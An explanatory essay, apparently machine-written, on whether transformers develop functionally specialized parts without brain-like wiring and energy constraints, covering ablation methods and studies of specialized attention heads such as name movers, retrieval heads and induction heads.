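# Functional specialization in transformers trained without brain-like constraints

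## The argument from brain constraints, and the terms needed to test it

A network is functionally specialized when one part of it matters much more for one kind of task than for others. Human brains show a good deal of specialization. One patch of cortex responds mainly to faces, another set of regions mainly to language, and damage to such an area can take away one ability while sparing most of the rest. A common explanation is that long nerve fibres and active nerve cells use a lot of resources, and keeping related work in one place reduces the need for both. Ordinary training doesn't limit wiring or activity in this way in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. If brains are modular partly because of the resources that wiring and activity use, what should we expect of a transformer?

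According to the disanalogy argument, brains are modular because of constraints that transformers lack, so brain modularity is no guide to transformers. These brain-like constraints are pressures on biological brains that are absent from ordinary transformer training, such as limits on wiring and energy use, or a history of evolution under changing goals.

The word "modular" covers two different properties. Structural modularity means dense connections within groups of parts and sparse connections between groups, which is how *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* defines modules in the brain's wiring. A functional module is a group of parts that serve the same function and have little effect on other functions. If two densely connected clusters each do half of every job, the wiring is modular, but neither cluster is a functional module. *A Review of Modularization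 Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) treats modular wiring as necessary but not sufficient for functional modularity.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it:

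x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the stream before layer l, and f_l is what the layer computes. The vector's width, which is its number of entries, is the same at every layer.

In a standard design each layer has two stages. The first consists of attention heads, parallel components that move information between token positions. After "The keys on the cabinet", for instance, a head at the last word can bring forward the information that the subject was plural, which the model needs in order to continue with "are". The second stage is a feed-forward layer, which handles each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function φ, and adds its output weights to the stream in proportion:

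h = φ(w_in · x), and the neuron adds h × w_out

Each head and each neuron therefore adds its own term to the sum, as *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains in detail. A neuron in this sense differs from a unit, which is one coordinate of a layer's output vector. Thousands of neurons can add to the same unit. The difference matters because studies that use the localizer usually select units. The localizer is a test borrowed from neuroscience that finds selective parts by comparing their responses to two matched sets of stimuli.

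Adding rather than overwriting has a consequence for wiring. Once a component has added its term, the term stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. The input to any component is thus the sum of the outputs of all the components before it, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain, and a diagram of the model has an arrow from every component to every later one. A neuron in layer 30 can use what a head added in layer 2 as readily as what a head added in layer 29. One can even compute the strength of such a link by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a reader's summary of an influential analysis by the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual name for the result, "virtual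 weights". Distance appears nowhere in the calculation. (The account leaves out the rescaling that most models apply before each layer, which complicates the algebra but adds no charge for distance.)

An arrow in the diagram means only that one part can influence another. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, and two heads can add to disjoint subspaces and have no effect on each other. If a head adds only along the direction (1, 0, 0) and a later neuron responds only to the direction (0, 1, 0), the virtual weight between them is zero, even though the architecture allows the link. Any separation between parts in different layers must therefore come from the weights learned in training, and it can't be determined from the architecture alone.

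According to the same summary, one could rotate all the stream's coordinates and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the model's behaviour, because layers read from the stream and add to it linearly. The architecture therefore gives no reason for a single coordinate of the stream to have a single meaning. Neurons differ because φ acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result.

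### Three explanations from biology

The wiring-cost explanation is based on the fact that longer nerve fibres take more material to build, more energy to run and more time to carry a signal. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether wiring cost alone could produce modules. They evolved small simulated networks to detect whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina contained a pattern of interest. In one condition, selection favoured only performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, though this second objective affected selection only a quarter of the time.

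After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost had a modularity score Q of 0.42, against 0.18 for the rest. (Q compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance.) The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56% of the trials with a connection cost and in none of the others. The networks with a connection cost also adapted faster when the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", typically solving the new task in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

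Clune and colleagues then searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout this space, both modular and non-modular. This result gives the disanalogy argument its strongest support, because selection on performance alone does not favor the modular networks and so rarely produces them. The same may not hold for transformers, because random mutation in a tiny network is a very different search from gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error) over billions of weights.

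A second explanation concerns changing goals. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved networks under "modularly varying goals", where the task changes periodically but each new task recombines the same subproblems. The networks became modular under varying goals but non-modular under a fixed one. Kashtan and Alon suggested that repeated switching may push a population towards a region of possible networks where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that modular networks seem to occupy this region. When the goal changes, a network that computes "left" and "right" in separate parts has to change only the part that combines them. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change, that it fails in some types of network, and that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way.

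The energy explanation is that the brain saves energy if only a few cells are active at a time, and giving each kind of task its own cells is one way to keep most of them quiet. The brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *Annual Research Review*, a survey of how brain networks develop. It is uncertain how severely energy limits brain activity. One well-known estimate was that less than 1% of the brain is substantially active at once, but *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* rejects it because it relied on measurements from cold-blooded animals, whose nerve impulses use more energy than those of warm-blooded animals, though the latter still use a lot.

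In the theory in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), cells specialize because they save energy and their firing rates cannot fall below zero. Saving energy is not enough by itself. Suppose two neurons carry two independent quantities, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If each neuron carries one quantity, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from going negative. The rates are then a + 1 and b + 1, and average total activity is 2. If the neurons instead carry the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, they hold the same information, but either value can drop to −√2. Each neuron then needs a baseline of √2, and average total activity rises to about 2.83, so the unmixed code uses less energy. If rates could fall below zero, neither code would need a baseline and both would have the same summed squared activity, so unmixing would save no energy.

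*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows the same contrast in simulations of a small network that performed a "what" task and a "where" task. With nonnegative activity and a penalty on weights and activity, the neurons split into two populations, one for each task. Without those constraints, single neurons responded to both features.

All three explanations assume that modularity exists, which is itself disputed. Barrett (2013), in *A Hierarchical Model of the Evolution of Human Brain Specializations*, reports little agreement on whether higher-level processes such as reasoning are specialized at all. According to *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, nobody has conclusively established how the brain's structure maps onto its functions. Hanna and colleagues note that the brain's language network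 also has critics, some of whom object that the case for it relies too heavily on brain imaging.

### The disanalogy argument in two versions

No single author in this literature sets out the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction from premises that different authors state, some of them in passing. The weak version concerns evidence:

1. Brains are modular because of brain-like constraints. (Clune and colleagues supply the case for wiring cost, Kashtan and Alon for changing goals, and *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* for energy.)
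2. Ordinary transformer training imposes none of these constraints. (*Growing Brains* (2023) contrasts brains, which keep connections local, with artificial networks, which do not. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, point out that nothing in a language model's training objective penalizes the number of active neurons.)
3. If a cause fully accounts for a trait in one system, and a second system lacks that cause, then the trait in the first system is no evidence about the second.
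4. So brain modularity is no evidence about whether transformers are modular.

The strong version keeps the first two premises and makes a prediction:

1. Brains are modular because of brain-like constraints.
2. Ordinary transformer training imposes none of these constraints.
3. Networks that face no such constraint do not become modular.
4. So transformers will not be modular.

Several papers come close to the strong version's third premise. *Range, not Independence* describes biological constraints as necessary for modularity, though its evidence comes from small networks and one pair of tasks. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) proposes a training method with a connection cost to induce modularity in "otherwise non-modular networks". *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) claims that in biology, structure must exist before learning begins and does not arise as a by-product of scale. If the same is true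 of AI, making a uniform transformer bigger should produce little specialization.

Clear functional modules in ordinary transformers would refute the strong version of the argument. They would not refute the weak version, which is about inference, because a conclusion can be true even when a particular piece of evidence does not support it. They would, however, cast doubt on the premise about causes. Han and colleagues argue that if specialization appears without an energy constraint on activity, then that constraint is not necessary for it, and some pressure common to brains and transformers, such as the need to keep different computations from interfering, may be enough.

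Because of the word "fully", the weak version is strictly correct only if brain-like constraints were certain to make brains modular on their own. As an illustration, suppose someone gives even odds to the idea that modularity is a general result of learning many tasks, in which case brains would be certain to have it. Suppose also that, if the idea is false, the constraints would still have made brains modular with probability 0.9. Seeing a modular brain then raises the probability of the idea from 50% to about 53%, which is close to no evidence. If the constraints would have made brains modular with probability 0.5 instead, it rises to 67%. The people who study these constraints do not claim that they were certain to produce modularity on their own. Clune and colleagues write that modularity probably has several causes, and the *Annual Research Review* reports that minimizing wiring cost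 fails to reproduce all the features of real brain networks. A more defensible conclusion is that brain modularity is weak evidence about transformers.

### What transformers have instead

The premise that transformers lack these constraints is also weaker than it seems. Ordinary training does not penalize distance or activity, but some of its other features might favour specialization.

Weight decay is the closest to a cost. Developers commonly add a term to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, which amounts to penalizing the sum of the squared weights. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) treats penalties of this kind, known as regularization, as machine learning's counterpart to energy saving in the brain. The match is partial because, as *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* observes, machine learning mostly penalizes weights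 and less often activity. Weight decay also doesn't penalize distance, but this may not matter much, since Clune and colleagues got similar results when their penalty counted connections and ignored length.

Weight decay, however, penalizes the squares of the weights rather than the number of connections, so it can reward spreading a job across many connections, which is the opposite of what the wiring-cost argument needs. For example, when two inputs carry the same signal, one weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 have the same effect and incur a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the claim in its title, but the discussion there raises a similar doubt about dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training and might lead later neurons to form more connections as a hedge.

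The nonlinear function φ is a second candidate. When φ is the ReLU function, max(0, x), a neuron's activity cannot go negative, which meets one of the energy theory's two conditions. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* reports that ReLU networks develop more modular and more brain-like responses. However, most current large language models use smoother functions, often multiplied by a second signal that can be positive or negative, so this condition mostly doesn't hold in them. φ still acts on each neuron separately, which is a weaker reason to expect single neurons to specialize.

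Finite width is also a kind of constraint, because space in the residual stream is scarce. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, another reader's notes on the Anthropic analysis, points out that a model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. It is hard to say how this affects specialization. It could favour parts that use only a few directions, or it could equally force unrelated functions to share directions, because a stream with 1,000 dimensions cannot give each of 5,000 features its own dimension.

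Finally, attention heads are separate by design. Each has its own weights and its own small subspace before training starts. Designers don't choose what each head does, but they do impose the division into heads, so specialized heads are weaker evidence of spontaneous modularity than specialized groups of neurons within one feed-forward layer. Mixture-of-experts models build in a limit on activity as well as a partition, because their designers split a layer into groups of neurons called experts and the model uses only some of them for each input.

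The training objective of a language model is always next-token prediction, which resembles the fixed goal that produced non-modular networks in Kashtan and Alon's experiments. But the training text moves from legal prose to computer code to dialogue, and each of these recombines many of the same subproblems. Nobody designed this variation to resemble modularly varying goals, and it may not work like them, but it is enough to make "none of these constraints" an overstatement.

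### Four grades of evidence

Whether a transformer counts as modular depends on how strictly "modular" is defined. This section distinguishes four findings, each harder to obtain than the last.

The least demanding sense of specialization is a selective response, in which a part is more active for one kind of input than for another. Neuroscientists find the language network by looking for regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. A selective response does not show that the part has any effect. A transformer component may be more active for French text without influencing which word the model predicts next.

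Showing a selective causal effect requires an intervention. The researcher ablates the part, meaning they remove its contribution, and finds that performance falls much more on one kind of task than on others. For example, accuracy on grammar might drop from 90% to 60% while accuracy on arithmetic drops only from 85% to 84%. This is functional specialization as defined at the outset, provided that removing a random part of the same size does not produce the same pattern. The result could still mislead, because grammar might be the more fragile ability and the first to fail after many kinds of damage. Barrett's account of the brain's face area describes the same kind of effect, since damage there can impair face recognition and leave recognition of other objects relatively intact.

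In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to part B does the reverse. This rules out the explanation that one task is simply easier to disrupt. If grammar were merely more fragile than arithmetic, any damage that impaired arithmetic would also impair grammar. The evidence is stronger when the pattern holds for many tasks of each kind, because two tasks can differ in length, vocabulary or answer format as well as in the ability being studied.

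Separability is the hardest of these findings to establish. It is the degree to which one part can be understood, changed or removed without changing what the others do. A double dissociation is not enough to show it, because both parts may depend on the same earlier layers, and a change to part A that doesn't affect test scores may still alter what part B receives on inputs outside the test. Small side effects also add up. A part whose removal lowers the score on each of forty other tasks by one point is still selective, but it is hardly separable.

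The evidence needed to refute the strong version of the disanalogy argument depends on where "modular" falls on this scale. A few careful ablation experiments could refute it if "modular" means only that some parts have selective causal effects. If "modular" means separable, even finding many specialized parts might not refute it.

### How to remove a part

All the causal grades rely on ablation, and the result depends on what replaces the original activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Patched ablation replaces it with its value on another input, usually one that differs in a single respect and has a different correct answer.

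A toy model with two neurons, A and B, chooses between "are" and "is" after phrases like "The keys on the cabinet". Its score in favour of "are" is 2A + 2B − 16. Neuron A is 5 when the subject is plural and 3 when it is singular, with a mean of 4. Neuron B is always 4. The score is therefore +2 for "The keys" and −2 for "The key", so the model is right both times. The table shows the score for "The keys on the cabinet" after each kind of ablation.

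| Ablation | A set to | Score | B set to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +2 | 4 | +2 |
| Zero | 0 | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| Patched, from "The key on the cabinet" | 3 | −2 | 4 | +2 |

Patching A changes the answer to the one that fits a singular subject, while mean ablation favors neither answer. Zero ablation moves the score to −8, four times as far from zero as any normal input does. It also makes B look almost as important as A, although B carries no information about number. Hanna and colleagues object to zero ablation more generally because activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance may result from losing the part or only from putting the model in an unusual state. Mean ablation is gentler but can still produce combinations of values that never occur naturally, and they see patching as the way to avoid this problem.

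Patching is also limited, because it detects only what differs between the two inputs. If B held the information that a verb must come next, that information would be the same for both sentences, so patching B would have no effect even though the model needs it. A patched ablation therefore identifies the parts that decide between two answers, while a zero or mean ablation can also identify parts that the task needs as background. Han and colleagues used patched values for their main ablation experiments and report similar results with zero and mean ablation.

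None of the three shows that a part is enough for a task. To test this, researchers ablate everything except the part. A circuit is a small subgraph of a model that keeps the model's behaviour on one task the same when the rest of the model is ablated.

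## Attention heads with distinct jobs

Many early claims about specialized parts in transformers concerned attention heads, because a head's attention weights show directly which words it connects. At each position i, a head turns the stream vector into a query q_i. It also turns the vector at every position j that it has access to into a key k_j and a value v_j. It then computes

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

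o_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The weight a_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the shares sum to 1. The matrix W_O converts the weighted sum of values into o_i, the vector that the head adds to the stream.

In the sentence "She ate the apple", a head that links direct objects to their verbs might have a scaled match q · k / √d at "apple" of 4 for "ate" and 0 for each of the other three words. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, "ate" gets 54.6 / 57.6 of the attention, or about 95%. Almost everything the head adds to the stream at "apple" therefore comes from "ate", and later layers can use it to represent the apple as the thing she ate.

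The head has no matching verb to attend to at "the", but its weights must still sum to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues studied this in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), using BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. When a head's job doesn't apply, most of its attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Small changes in that attention barely affect BERT's output, so the researchers suspect that attending to the separator is a way for the head to do nothing.

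### Specialized heads in early transformers

The direct-object head is a real example from BERT. Clark and colleagues treated each of the model's 144 heads as a classifier that picks, for every word, the other word it attends to most. They compared these picks with the grammatical annotations in a newspaper corpus. Their baseline was the best fixed offset, such as always picking the word two places to the left.

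| Relation | Example | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object to verb | "apple" to "ate" | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner to noun | "the" to "apple" | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Subject to verb | "she" to "ate" | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifier to noun | "apple" to "pie" | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

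No single head does well at grammar as a whole, and for some relations the best head is hardly better than the baseline. These figures also measure only where the heads attend, so at most they show that the heads respond selectively.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went a step further by removing heads. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and studied the encoder, the half of the model that processes the English sentence. It had 6 layers of 8 heads, 48 in all. They found three roles among the heads that contributed most to the output:

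- Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position, the previous or the next word, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads tracked a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a fixed offset. On one English–Russian dataset, the best head for finding a verb's direct object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the offset.
- One head in the first layer of every model pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked one of the two rarest words in 83% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word.

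To find out whether the other heads mattered, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned gate g_i between 0 and 1 and added a charge for open gates. Training by gradient descent can't handle a plain count of open gates, because a count changes in jumps. They therefore made each gate random and penalized the probability that it was open:

L = L_translation + λ Σ_i (1 − P(g_i = 0))

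A larger λ closes more gates. Training continued from the fully trained model, updating both the encoder and the gates. The decoder, the half that writes the translation, was frozen so that it could not take over the encoder's jobs. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed.

On the main English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. (BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations, and the full model scored 29.6.) On the subtitle dataset, 4 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads with recognizable roles were the last to be removed, and every role was still present when the subtitle model had 17 heads left.

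Ordinary training doesn't include the penalty on open gates, but the penalty didn't create the roles, since Voita and colleagues had found them before adding it. When they pruned more heads, however, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. Penalizing the number of heads thus pushed several jobs into the same head, whereas penalizing connections separated jobs in the networks that Clune and colleagues evolved.

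### Specialists or redundancy

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In a large English–French model, only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads significantly affected the BLEU score when removed individually, and in four of those eight cases the score rose. One head was enough in most layers, but reducing the last encoder-decoder attention layer to one head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

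Results like these could mean that a few heads are specialists and the rest do little. They could also mean that several heads can do the same job, so any one of them can be removed as long as the others stay.

Michel and colleagues' figures show that many heads were dispensable only while others remained, so the first reading, that these heads did nothing, can't be the full story. Removing any one of 88 of the 96 encoder heads was harmless, but removing 80% of these heads together lowered the score from about 36 BLEU to about 30. Across the whole model, they could remove about 20% of the heads before the score dropped noticeably, and about 40% in BERT. Voita and colleagues could prune much further, probably because they kept training the encoder, which let the remaining heads take over.

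Redundant heads need not be copies of one another. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model from Alibaba. In most layers, at least one pair of heads had nearly orthogonal outputs, meaning they added to the residual stream in unrelated directions. Heads that were critical for processing long texts were in the same layers as heads that could be removed with almost no loss in performance.

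The two readings can also both be true. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer with H heads and data that contain F hidden features. With modified attention functions that let an unneeded head contribute little or nothing, about H − F heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. If a translation encoder with 48 heads and 10 features worked like this, 38 heads would be removable and the remaining 10 would all be specialists. However, pruning results alone don't establish which heads contribute in the intact model, because they show only which heads can be removed without much loss.

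### Backup heads

Tracing a single task through the intact model gives a better test. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 144 heads, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Four others use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues tested copying directly, these heads put the right name among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

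Other heads can take over the name movers' copying, even though the name movers look clearly specialized. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the circuit's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. They labelled the eight strongest of the heads that took over "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the subject, "John".

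In the intact model a few heads, the name movers, do most of the copying, but other heads can do it when those are removed. Ablation can therefore miss functional specialization that is really there. A neuroscientist who damaged only the name movers would conclude that they hardly matter for the task. The 26-head circuit is also incomplete, because removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model can have very different effects. In a search for the sets of heads with the largest difference, the gap reached 87% of the original preference for "Mary".

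Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the backup behaviour, since a model trained with parts randomly disabled might learn to have backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for backups, though it may still encourage them. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, a later attention layer increased its contribution and made up for part of the loss.

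In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation, or self-repair, for single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the correct next token, with how much that score falls when the head is ablated. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of many models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

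Part of it comes from plain rescaling. Before a model turns the final stream vector into predictions, it divides the vector by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to some S′ and everything that remains grows:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The drop is 38% smaller, although no other part has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair in practice.

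Some of the self-repair also comes from two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress whatever name the name movers copy. These heads suppress the name less when the name movers copy it less strongly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to these two heads. The backup name movers work by a different mechanism.

Rescaling and weaker opposition make the redundancy reading less convincing, because they reduce the effect of an ablation without any spare component doing the missing job. They don't support separability, though, since in each case other components contribute more, or oppose less, than before. The main point in favor of separability is that the disturbance may be local, since McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an attention layer usually changed the output of only a few later layers.

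### Retrieval heads

Researchers have since found specialized heads in much larger models. The best-studied kind is the retrieval head, which copies information from earlier in a long text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified these heads with a "needle in a haystack" test. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that receive the head's largest attention weight as the model writes them. Heads that score above 0.1 count as retrieval heads.

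In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold. Masking the top 50, about 5% of the total, reduced every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less damage. Masking the retrieval heads made little difference when a Mistral model answered exam questions and maths problems directly, but it greatly reduced the model's performance when it wrote out its reasoning first, because it then had to look back at the question and its own earlier steps.

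A retrieval head looks things up, an operation that many kinds of task can need, but the brain regions in the disanalogy argument are usually specialized for a domain such as faces or language. A model could divide its operations among heads and still use the same heads in every domain.

Later work confirms that these heads matter but makes it less certain which heads they are. In the preprint *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, independent researcher Bayram (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and classed between 4% and 9% of their heads as retrieval heads. In OLMo-2, masking the 87 retrieval heads cut recall of a hidden passphrase from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. This contrast alone is not a double dissociation. Two reasonable ways of detecting retrieval heads also often picked different ones. Of the heads picked by either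 method, both picked 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in OLMo-2. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the original score counts only word-for-word copying, so it can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning.

The set of active heads also changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored the heads separately for each token that a model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were retrieving at any one step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads (23%) did so at least once. As they masked more of the heads active at each step, between 4 and 7 of the usual top 20 retrieval heads became active in their place. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 heads per step. Backup was far less effective than for the name movers in GPT-2, but the masking was also unusually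 well targeted, because they first let the model choose a token and then masked exactly the heads that had attended to it.

About 3% of the heads in a model retrieve regularly, and only these are specialized in any strong sense. Counting every head that ever retrieves raises the share of retrieval heads to 23% or more.

### Heads tied to reasoning

The evidence for reasoning heads is weaker. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences in a model's written reasoning. With all its heads intact, the model solved 64.1% of a set of maths problems. *Thought Anchors* reports no significant loss after ablating 128 of the model's 1,920 heads, whether receiver heads or others. Ablating 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 28%, while ablating 512 random heads lowered it to 37%. The difference is statistically significant, but removing random heads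 still caused most of the same drop. Receiver heads matter somewhat more than others for reasoning, but these results don't show that they matter only for reasoning.

Results are clearer for narrower kinds of reasoning. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted heads into three roles in step-by-step deduction, and ablated the top eight in Microsoft's phi-4 and the top five in Qwen and Llama models. Removing the heads for all three roles reduced correct reasoning almost to zero. The models still wrote proof-like text, then guessed the answer. Removing the heads for any one role affected MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, no more than removing random heads. But removing the heads for all three hurt MMLU much more than removing the same share of random heads, so these heads also serve tasks beyond deduction exercises.

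These roles don't carry over reliably from model to model. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the heads assigned to a logical role consistently hurt Qwen3 more than removing unassigned heads did. In Llama 3.1 the roles were not clearly distinct from one another, and Mistral's accuracy dropped sharply whichever heads were removed. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by how much they combine information instead of just passing it on. Removing the combining heads first lowered accuracy faster than removing heads at random, but the decline may be more gradual in a 14-billion-parameter model, which has more capacity to compensate.

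The result can also depend on the ablation method. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) identified heads that become important when a model is trained further to reason. Under mean ablation, removing either these heads or a set of heads from the original model lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of computing a meaningful average over maths problems that differ in length and content. It therefore relies on zero ablation, and treats the result only as evidence that a model needs the heads in some way.

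### One head, several jobs

All of these experiments treat the head as the natural unit to study, but there is direct evidence against this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a head in a four-layer transformer that performs different functions in different contexts. Ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the drop in performance shows that the head matters but not what it does. Wang and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem in GPT-2 small, where induction heads, known for continuing repeated sequences, also supplied the position of the repeated name.

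Multi-purpose heads also appear in newer models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) forced selected heads to attend almost entirely to one related word and measured whether translation improved. Some heads helped with only one relation. Others, in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, helped across several relations, languages and grammatical phenomena. The paper suggests that the output these heads add to the residual stream includes a component that several tasks can use.

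One job can also be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke attention layers down into simpler learned units, each of which moves one kind of information between certain kinds of tokens. About 25% of the units were spread over more than one head, while others, such as those for induction, were mostly in a single head. If two heads each supply half of a signal and each also has a separate job, ablating one would weaken the shared function and destroy that head's separate one, so the ablation would not isolate either function. The review claims that heads take on more functions as models grow. If so, heads in the small open models used in these studies may be more specialized than those in today's largest systems.

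### The designer's division

Attention heads start out with the same form and differ only in their random initial weights, but training distributes work unevenly among them. Retrieval heads emerge even though the next-word prediction objective does not specify them and training does not penalize distance or activity. If "modular" means only that some parts have selective causal effects, retrieval heads are evidence against the strong version of the disanalogy argument.

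The designer divides each attention layer into heads before training, so each head can detect one relation without interfering with the others. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) uses this division to explain why heads specialize and why some can be pruned safely. Spreading a fixed number of key dimensions over several heads reduces interference between relations, but heads that are too small cannot represent a relation at all. On this account, some of the separation between heads comes from the architecture.

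Head size affects how many heads specialize. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compared models of the same size that had either many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. Pretraining loss hardly changed, but the models with wider heads had a higher proportion of retrieval heads and retrieved better from long texts. A figure such as "5% of heads" therefore partly reflects how the designer divided the layer. Training determined what the heads do within those divisions, but some functions are spread over several heads, which suggests that training alone would not always have produced the same divisions.

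## How attention heads come to specialize during training

Swapping two heads in the same layer changes nothing, because the layer adds up their outputs. If two heads started with the same weights, gradient descent would give them the same update at every step and they would stay identical. In practice, each head starts with its own small random weights. These differences are too slight to give the heads distinct functions, so something in training has to enlarge them. The loss measures only prediction error, so dividing the work among heads must itself improve prediction.

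### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed the formation of one kind of head across 34 transformers. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred: after A B ... A, it raises the probability of B. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again later, the head favours "Lovelace". Treating each name as one token, this takes two heads in different layers:

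1. At "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds to the stream the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", the query of the induction head matches that information, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it to the output.

The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens. An ordinary one-layer model doesn't learn it, because a head can't use the output of another head in the same layer.

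Induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the loss curve has a visible bump at that point. The models also began to benefit much more from context, which Olsson and colleagues measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that the model gives the right token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the jump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, induction heads made the models better at completing repeats of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley" until then.

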